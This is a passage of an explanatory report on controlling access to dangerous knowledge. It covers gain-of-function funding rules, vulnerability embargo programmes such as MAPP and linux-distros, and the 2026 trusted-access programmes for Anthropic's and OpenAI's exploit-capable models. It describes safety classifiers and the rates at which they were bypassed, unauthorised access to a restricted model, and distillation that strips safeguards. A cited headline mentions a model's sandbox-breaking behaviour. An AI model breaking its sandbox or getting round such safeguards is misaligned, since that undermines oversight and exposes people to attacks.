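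| March 2012 | Review of federally funded projects | Seven kinds of dangerous result, with any of 15 pathogens or toxins |
| February 2013 | Health department funding rules | Making H5N1 spread through the air between mammals |
| October 2014 to December 2017 | Federal funding pause | Making flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals |
| December 2017 | New health department rules | Enhancing any pathogen until it could cause a pandemic |
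| May 2024 | Combined federal policy | Both pandemic pathogens and other research open to misuse |

The 2012 policy let agencies deal with risks at the start of a project instead of when a paper was ready to print. If other precautions were not enough, an agency could ask for voluntary cuts to a publication, classify the work or end the funding. In its first review, NIH examined 381 outside projects involving the listed agents and found ten that raised concern, seven of them on flu.

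The 2013 rules allowed funding only if the modified virus could also arise in nature. Epstein considers this the most important condition, because if a virus would never arise naturally, the only outbreak to prepare for is one caused by its escape from a laboratory. The 2024 policy dropped the condition.

The 2017 rules seem to have covered very little research in practice, since the health department reviewed only four projects under them in about seven years. Yet in one survey, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might create the kind of pathogens the rules cover. Some probably misunderstood the definition, and others may have worked at the same institution. But Epstein would not find it reassuring if professionals misunderstood the rules or if the rules often went unapplied.

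The Trump administration then replaced case-by-case approval with a ban on funding. In June 2025 NIH issued instructions for ending or suspending "dangerous gain-of-function" projects, experiments that make a pathogen more harmful in specified ways. The White House science office approved a permanent policy on 20 July 2026 to replace the 2024 one (ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026)). The new policy bars federal money for such work in the United States and for certain research abroad, and requires independent review of other risky projects.

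Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists increased transmissibility and a change in the species a pathogen can infect among the dangerous outcomes, so NIH probably could not fund either of the 2011 experiments today. But the ban depends on the government's control of its own grants. Epstein notes that the executive branch cannot regulate privately funded research without authority from Congress, so a group with private money could still do a similar experiment and send the paper to a journal.

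## Advance notice of software flaws to vetted companies

The US government never managed to set up a list of approved readers for two papers on bird flu, but software makers have run similar lists for years. They tell selected companies about a flaw before publishing the patch, and those companies promise to keep it secret until an agreed date. Security specialists call this period an embargo.

One reason for early notice is to protect customers who install patches late. Until they do, companies that sell security products can protect them with a signature, a description of an attack that the product uses to recognise and block it. If a flaw lets someone take over a server by sending an overlong username, the signature might block every username of more than 500 characters. Companies need time to write a signature and check that it does not block honest users.

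Early notice also helps companies whose products share components. If five companies sell systems built on the same code and one patches a flaw in it first, attackers can study that patch and attack the other four companies' customers. All five therefore try to release their patches on the same day, so they all need to know about the flaw beforehand.

### Microsoft's programme for security companies

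Microsoft releases most of its patches on the second Tuesday of each month. By 2008, exploits sometimes appeared within hours of the release, a pattern eWeek calls "Exploit Wednesday". That August, Microsoft announced the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives security companies details of the flaws before the patches come out. In SC Magazine's *Microsoft unveils two programs to help customers patch*, a Microsoft manager explained that members would get the information "just in time" to write signatures, which limited the chance that it would reach attackers.

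Members receive a technical description of each flaw and guidance on detecting attacks. They sometimes also get proof-of-concept code, a working demonstration of the flaw that an attacker could adapt. To join, a company must sign a non-disclosure agreement and sell products that actively protect Microsoft's customers. It must write its own signatures, show that it can keep Microsoft's data safe, and declare any duty to report flaws to someone else. Microsoft excludes companies that make attack tools, including tools for penetration testing. Ten days after each release, members report how useful the data was, and after 30 days they report which flaws they covered. Microsoft can suspend or expel members that don't meet its requirements.

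The amount of notice depends on how far Microsoft trusts the member.

| Tier | Notice before the monthly release | Intended members |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Companies under a legal duty to report flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Companies with no such duty |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | Experienced members that share data on threats |
| Validate | Not published | Invited members that test Microsoft's guidance |

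Microsoft originally gave members 24 hours' notice and extended this to three business days in 2013, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Extends MAPP To Incident Responders* (2013). By 2025 most members again got 24 hours, but a smaller vetted group could learn of flaws two weeks ahead. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) reports that about 100 companies belonged to the programme that year, at least 19 of them Chinese.

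### The leak of March 2012

The Italian researcher Luigi Auriemma found a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. He gave it to the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to the software's maker. Microsoft released a patch on 13 March 2012, and within days code that could crash unpatched computers was circulating on a Chinese website.

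Auriemma recognised his own work in the code. SecurityWeek reported that the code also contained markers used by Microsoft's security response centre, so it had evidently passed through Microsoft. The company acknowledged in *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) that the details appeared to match what it had sent to MAPP members. In May, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that the company had removed a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, from the programme for breaking its non-disclosure agreement.

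The markers are good public evidence that confidential material leaked. The case against DPTech rests on Microsoft's own investigation, and Microsoft would not say how it had identified DPTech or exactly what DPTech had done (Dark Reading's *Microsoft Fingers Chinese Firewall/IPS Vendor In Windows Exploit Leak*). The damage was limited because the code appeared after the patch, so customers who had installed the patch were safe.

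### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

The evidence for a second leak is much weaker. In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft planned to release a patch on 8 July. Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reports that the company notified MAPP members on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, which was 14 days, five days and one day before the release.

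Attackers were trying to exploit the SharePoint flaws by 7 July, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities* (2025). The company blamed two groups working for the Chinese state and a third that it believed, with moderate confidence, was based in China. The third group began installing ransomware on 18 July. Dozens of government agencies and companies were compromised, according to FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank. The Chinese government denied involvement.

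In an interview reproduced in Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers*, Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative concluded that "a leak happened here somewhere". He cited the timing and the fact that the attackers' exploit got past the patch released the next day. Other specialists found it suspicious that several groups were attacking at once.

But there are other explanations. It was public knowledge after the May contest that SharePoint could be broken into, and skilled attackers may have found the flaw themselves. They could also have worked out how to get past the patch by studying it after 8 July. Microsoft's staff and the contest's organiser, Childs's own employer, also knew the details. If a member did leak the flaw, it was probably one that received the earlier notices, because a company told on 7 July would have had only hours to pass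 it on.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported, from unnamed sources, that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak from the programme. In August the company would not give the status of its investigation. It had already reduced access in July for members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government (Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). These members no longer receive proof-of-concept code and now get six hours' notice. But they can stay in the programme, and in November 2026 Microsoft still listed Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies as partners.

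The new limit depends on a company's legal duties, so Microsoft could impose it without proving that anyone had leaked. It had removed Chinese members without such proof before, dropping Huawei in 2019 and Qihoo 360 in 2020 after the United States put them under export controls.

### China's 48-hour rule

China's rule on reporting software flaws took effect in September 2021. The Wire China describes it as requiring companies to report all flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. The text is somewhat narrower, placing the duty on companies that supply a product and encouraging others to report what they find. The rule also forbids anyone to share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

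Officials expected more than the text seems to require. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a vast number of programs, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. Security researchers would consider that correct. In December the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

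A Chinese member of MAPP may therefore have conflicting obligations. The non-disclosure agreement forbids it to pass on a flaw before the patch is out, but its government may expect a report within 48 hours. Two weeks' notice would force the member to breach one obligation, while six hours' notice lets it meet both, because Microsoft publishes the patch well before the 48 hours are up. Twenty-four hours' notice would also have resolved the legal conflict, but six hours leaves less time for anyone to misuse the information.

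Dakota Cary, a consultant who studies Chinese hacking, found that China's foreign intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, can see the flaws companies report. The ministry also runs a separate database, which 12 of the 19 Chinese members had agreed to support. Ten of those 12 were in the top tier, whose members must submit at least 20 flaws a year, including three critical ones. They could meet that quota with flaws they found themselves, so the agreements show a close relationship with the ministry but do not show that members handed over Microsoft's data.

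Cary and another consultant, Adam Kozy, both saw reasons to include Chinese companies. Microsoft has customers in China who need protection, and Kozy thought the programme gave the United States a better view of what China could do. With shorter notice, customers in China may get signatures later than customers elsewhere.

### Twenty Linux distributors and a limit of 14 days

Linux is a free operating system that many organisations distribute in their own versions. Their security staff share unpublished flaws on a private mailing list called linux-distros, hosted by Openwall, a security project. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* names 20 member organisations, including Debian, Red Hat, Amazon and Microsoft. A companion list adds four makers of related systems.

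To join, an organisation needs users outside its own staff and at least a year's public record of releasing fixes within 10 days of a flaw becoming public. Someone already on the list, or active for years in the public security forum, must vouch for its representative. The members discuss each application in public. Once admitted, an organisation may share details of a flaw only with colleagues who need them to prepare the fix. It may not send customers the fix early, even if it doesn't say what the fix is for. A member that leaks information must tell the list at once and investigate.

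The embargo may last at most 14 days, and the organisers prefer less than seven. In *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format* (Solar Designer, 2012), the list's pseudonymous founder argued that short embargoes get fixes to users sooner and leave less time for leaks or for someone else to find the flaw. Marc Deslauriers of Ubuntu, one of the distributors, had objected that a week was not long to prepare and test an update.

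Members mostly keep to the 14-day limit. In Openwall's figures for January to July 2025, the median embargo for 44 reports was seven days. Five exceeded the limit, four by less than a day and one by six days. In that last case, the fix had been public since the third day of the embargo.

Linux developers often publish a fix before they explain that it closes a security hole, and hope nobody notices. This does not always work. In 2026 Hyunwoo Kim saw that the fixes for a Linux flaw called Copy Fail were insufficient. He posted a better patch openly the same day but told only a closed list of engineers why it mattered. Someone else read the patch, worked out the security problem and published it, which ended the embargo.

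### Meltdown and Spectre: seven months of secrecy

Fourteen days is too short for some repairs, as *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again* (Solar Designer, 2023) concedes about processor flaws. The best-known of these flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, stayed under embargo from June 2017 to January 2018.

Processors save time by predicting which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it used leaves traces in the cache, a small, fast memory. A malicious program can time how quickly it reads from different addresses and work out what the data was. Meltdown exposed the operating system's memory, mainly on Intel chips. Spectre exposed other programs' memory on nearly all modern processors. Both were especially worrying for cloud companies, whose customers share machines.

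Google's researchers reported the first findings to the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. The chipmakers and Google then told large companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, and some Linux developers. They planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018. Press reports later revealed that Intel had told the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba before it told the US government, whose cybersecurity officials learned of the flaws from the news. Intel told Congress that it had informed only companies that could help protect users. Nobody has shown that the Chinese government learned of the flaws early. If the 2021 rule had been in force, however, Lenovo would presumably have had to report them within 48 hours.

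Smaller companies and projects fared worse. The developers of OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security, got no warning, and those of FreeBSD, a similar system, heard only in late December. An executive at Joyent, a small cloud company, complained that others got a six-month head start. The embargo also gave its members a commercial advantage, because customers choosing between cloud providers that January had good reason to prefer a large one.

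Work on the fix revealed the secret early. Linux developers were publicly rushing in a major change that would slow computers down, with little explanation. On 26 December an AMD engineer explained in a public message why AMD's chips did not need the change, which hinted at the flaw. The Register, a technology news site, published the story on 2 January, and the companies made their announcement the next day, six days earlier than planned. Even seven months had not been enough to test everything. On 22 January Intel told customers to stop installing its first processor updates because they made some computers restart unexpectedly.

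### How many companies, and for how long

A simple model shows how the size of a list and the length of an embargo combine. Suppose each of *n* organisations has the same small chance *p* of leaking on any given day, independently of the others. Over *d* days, the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵈ

Nobody knows the true value of *p*. With a purely illustrative value of 1 in 10,000, the results are as follows.

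| Organisations told | Days of notice | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 20 | 7 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 14 | 13% |
| 10 | 216, as for Meltdown and Spectre | 19% |

Sharing a secret with a hundred companies for a day is therefore less risky than sharing it with ten for seven months. This supports Microsoft's practice of giving most members a day's notice or less and only a few longer. It also suggests that a controller who cannot shorten the list can reduce the risk by giving less notice.

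The model's weakest assumption is that all members are equally likely to leak. One company with a legal duty to inform an intelligence service, or with close ties to hackers, may be a greater risk than all the others together. Vetting can identify a declared legal duty more easily than a dishonest employee.

The model also leaves out people who were never on the list. Three teams found Meltdown independently, and two found Spectre. AI models now seem to be making such coincidences common. The Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, writing as greg k-h (2026), says different groups are reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

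## Access programmes run by AI companies

Microsoft and the Linux distributors' mailing list give approved companies early notice of flaws that someone has already found. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving approved users AI models that can find new flaws in almost any software and write exploits for them. AI companies had restricted models before, but for other reasons.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

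In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent English, but held back the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the model in stages, starting with the smallest version (124 million weights) in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. It published the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November, and reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then the restriction no longer achieved much, because two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing, in August, six months after OpenAI's announcement.

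In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download the weights of its LLaMA models. About a week later someone posted the weights publicly online. Meta asked websites to take them down but could not recall copies people had already downloaded. In July it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Anthropic and OpenAI do not give out the weights of their flaw-finding models, so their approved users have no weights to leak.

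### Claude Mythos Preview and its first users

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, its model Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described several that developers had since patched. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

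The model's bigger advance was in exploiting flaws. When Anthropic tested whether its models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times (figures quoted in Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). In a later test, a Mythos model took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows flaw that was already public (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). An organisation that takes a week to install a patch has little protection against an attacker who works at that speed.

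Outside testers also found the model unusually strong. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks. The security company XBOW called it a significant step up over existing models at exploiting websites.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier called the launch a fantastic publicity move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. But the outside tests mostly measured attacks, and Anthropic itself acknowledged in May that public models could already find large numbers of flaws. Even if Schneier is right about finding flaws, there is still a case for restricting a model that is so much better at exploiting them. Willison, an independent software developer, also noticed the publicity value but thought extra time for trusted teams was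 a reasonable trade-off.

The launch partners were eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could search for flaws in their own code and in open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse, and they agreed to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 for each million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced.

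In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. Many supplied power, water, healthcare or communications, and each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were also admitted. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months.

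### What the partners found

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, the two most serious grades. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, including 400 rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

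In October Anthropic published a much larger total. Its partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were rated high or critical. The partners' figure comes from a survey that collected 33 reports from only some of them, and they did not all classify their findings the same way (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026)). Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

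The partners counted the flaws themselves, and unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not published the share they repaired. One partner, the consulting firm Booz Allen, said that a single analyst used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months.

### From 37,966 findings to 629 patches

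The results from open-source software are easier to check because Anthropic publishes a dashboard. On 2 November Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for findings by all its models over the previous year:

| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of those found |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
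| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 | 13% of those found |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12% of those reported |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside review, in many cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. The 94% figure therefore does not apply to most of what maintainers received. It is also generous, because it includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the code.

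The models also overrated the severity of flaws. By May, outside firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094, or 62% of those checked, were high or critical. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck later looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had graded, and found that Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two grades, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

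Garrity has been the programme's most persistent critic. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger, against the 629 on the dashboard. The ledger is a separate public list with a hash of each finding, which is a code computed from the flaw's details that does not reveal them. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has changed them. Garrity could not reconcile the ledger with the dashboard. His figure of 15 new fixes between September and November looks too low, because the dashboard's count rose from 421 to 629 over about the same period.

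Garrity also saw signs that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. His better evidence is that maintainers had already patched 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them. He also cited the ledger's 1,600 or more duplicates, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a repeat of another of the company's own findings, so most of them probably reflect poor bookkeeping.

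VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity thinks this undermines Anthropic's warnings about danger. The low number could equally mean that developers patched the flaws before attackers learned of them, which was the purpose of the programme. The count also leaves out most of what the partners found in their own private code.

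### Why verification and patching became the bottleneck

In the time between Garrity's two counts, the models produced about 11,800 new findings and maintainers released about 200 patches, or nearly 60 findings for every patch. Companies can pay for the models to search code faster, but people do most of the work after a finding is reported.

When a finding gets a full review, one of six outside firms reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and writes a report. The maintainer must then understand the problem, design a patch that does not break anything else, test it and release it. Flaws of high or critical severity took two weeks on average to patch. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

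Companies that search their own code avoid several of these steps because they don't have to convince a stranger that the flaw is real. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. It ran on Opus 4.7, an ordinary public model. Having companies search their own code evidently mattered more than the strength of the model.

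On 8 October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software and had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It launched a free service, OSS Scanner, that lets maintainers request a scan. Maintainers sort through the results themselves, so they don't have to wait for the reviewing firms. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he reviewed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still needed a decision, according to Garrity and to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. In the spring Stenberg had said that AI-assisted reports in general were often really good, though dealing with them took hours a day. Curl is among the most heavily examined programs in the world, so it probably has fewer serious flaws left to find than most.

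From January 2027, Anthropic plans to publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to maintainers, instead of 90, even if no patch exists, though it will agree different timetables for software that is hard to update. It argues that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too (Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*). The shorter deadline may push large companies to act, but an overloaded volunteer can do little to meet it. Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

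### One model, two products

In May Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to the public. On 9 June it released one anyway, in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing members. Anthropic explained that both were the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards lifted in Mythos. (A US government order suspended both for part of June.)

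The safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that check requests for signs of dangerous work. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead. VKTR, a trade news site, reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Users therefore no longer had to be on the trusted list to use the model, only to use it for hacking.

A penetration tester's request may look exactly like a criminal's, and classifiers cannot detect the intention behind it. Fable blocks penetration testing and exploit writing for everyone, so it frustrates some honest users. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and in early tests Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than the previous version. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before (Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug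 hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

A middle course gives customers the model's results without letting them instruct it. Since August, businesses have been able to run Claude Security on Mythos. They choose code to scan and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk, because a malicious user can then try to steer the model. This distinction is sensible, but a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only their own code.

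### The Cyber Verification Program in late 2026

Anthropic had also been running a second list, the Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its less powerful models for vetted security staff. On 6 October it merged the two programmes. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three tiers, all of which include Mythos. The rules stood as follows in early December, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

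| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Investigating attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Testing critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

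Existing Glasswing members moved to the top tier. Anthropic reviews new applicants for that tier together with the US government. Individuals applying for the lowest tier must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must confirm that they protect their accounts, and those in the upper two tiers must also confirm that they carry out background checks on staff. From 15 December, members of the lowest tier will also need sign-in methods that a fake website cannot capture.

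Members must normally let Anthropic keep records of their use so that it can look for abuse. They may work on their own organisation's systems and look independently for flaws in other organisations' software, for example to report them for a reward. They need separate approval to do security work for customers. Anthropic forbids some activities at every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, and can narrow or withdraw access whenever it sees activity that breaks its policies. On 1 December it also made Mythos 5.2 available to verified American public bodies on a government version of Amazon's cloud.

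Anthropic tested the tiers by having Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated attacks five times each (Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026)). Without membership, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. Under Defense Access, they interrupted 46, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 (68%), the same rate as with no safeguards. In the upper tiers, then, almost all the protection against this kind of attack has to come from vetting members and monitoring what they do.

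### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started with a longer list when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. A week after Glasswing began, it announced plans to expand the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. According to Willison (2026), individuals verify their identity with a photo of a government ID, which a company called Persona processes. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised objective criteria and, over time, automated decisions. The company thought it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

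OpenAI still kept a shorter list for its most permissive model. GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests, went first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. It could also analyse compiled programs without their source code, which helps specialists examine malware. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 early participants in Trusted Access and announced $10 million in credits for security teams. The company also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to American and British government testers.

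In May OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber for organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares the levels of access using a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for the flaw but offers to help check for vulnerable versions. For a Trusted Access member, it writes the exploit and a test server to try it on, but refuses to attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program for the live attack and tries it on the test server. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more capable.

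From June, individuals with access to the most permissive models had to switch on stronger account security, because anyone who stole an account would gain its privileges. By then Axios was describing the two companies' approaches as similar, with OpenAI giving unrestricted access only to vetted researchers, governments and corporate partners.

### A short list and a broad one

A short list can protect many people if its members make widely used software. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people outside Glasswing. Anthropic could also look closely at each of 200 organisations, which no company can do for thousands of individuals.

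But most organisations also run software that no Glasswing member maintains, and they have to configure and defend their own networks. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if that meant only 200,000, Anthropic's 200 partners were about 0.1 per cent of that number. OpenAI's list extended further, to independent researchers and small security teams. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks were early members of both lists.

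The weakness of a broad list is that an identity check reveals very little about what someone will do. The company therefore has to monitor use, and OpenAI warned that it might limit access where it could not do this well enough, for example when customers reached its models through another company's platform or asked it to keep no records.

The two approaches had largely converged by October, when Anthropic also had a broad lower tier with identity checks and a narrow upper one. Nobody has published figures showing which approach led to more repairs. OpenAI says its scanning tool, Codex Security, had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes of high- and critical-severity flaws by mid-April, but that tool is separate from the trusted list, and OpenAI may count fixes differently from Anthropic.

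### Unauthorised access and excluded defenders

An unauthorised group reportedly gained access to one of Anthropic's restricted models within days of its launch, according to VKTR. A company that hosts its own model can at least end such access once it notices, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. Anthropic also says other developers train their models on Claude's answers on an industrial scale, which can reproduce Claude's abilities without its safeguards. It previously reported that the techniques now in Fable 5.2 cut the data these developers could collect by 90% to 99%.

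Some complaints came from countries that were left out, including India, which had no members in Glasswing at first. Nasscom, which represents India's software industry, reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used around the world and should be included. India's financial markets regulator set up a task force in May to study the risks from tools like Mythos. The June expansion included Indian organisations, though Anthropic did not name them. In November, Data Ingenious, an email and software company in Jaipur, announced that it had access to Mythos 5.2, according to The Tech Portal. The company did not say which tier it was in.

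Smaller defenders object to the vetting. The security specialist Graham Helton compares it to the checks banks run on customers, in which behaviour that looks unusual attracts suspicion (Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*). A penetration tester's job involves a lot of unusual behaviour. Anthropic admits that approved users may still have some permitted work blocked and says it is reducing these blocks.

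The upper tiers remain closed to people who work alone, however good their record. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can provide a recent, redacted client reference or similar document. An established firm could gather this evidence in an afternoon, but a new one may have to wait a year to qualify, during which criminals can use any model they can get without applying.

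## The US government's control of access to AI models in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI drew up their own lists of trusted users in the spring of 2026. In June the US government began to influence who was on them. It offered AI companies a voluntary review of their new models, and ten days later used export law to stop foreigners from using two models already in service.

### Model weights on the control list in 2025

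The government had tried to control AI models once before, through their weights. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule added entry 4E091 to the control list, which covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the entry left out open-weight models because nobody can contain a file that anyone can download.

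The rule also sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits. Officials would normally refuse licences for countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. Most other countries faced a cap on the number of chips they could import.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers to a policy of not enforcing it. In practice, BIS had stopped enforcing the only entry written for model weights.

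### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order on AI security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs officials to build classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". They can also help officials choose those partners.

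The 30 days in the order run up to a model's release to trusted partners. Press reports often describe them as running up to public release, which can come much later. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to its first partners in April, two months before it sold a comparable model to the public. An earlier draft of the order allowed up to 90 days, and the administration shortened the period after companies objected that it would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026).

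The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and decide which patches were most urgent. Officials were to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few such organisations were on the companies' own lists. But the order relied on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found it unclear how agencies would pay for the new work.

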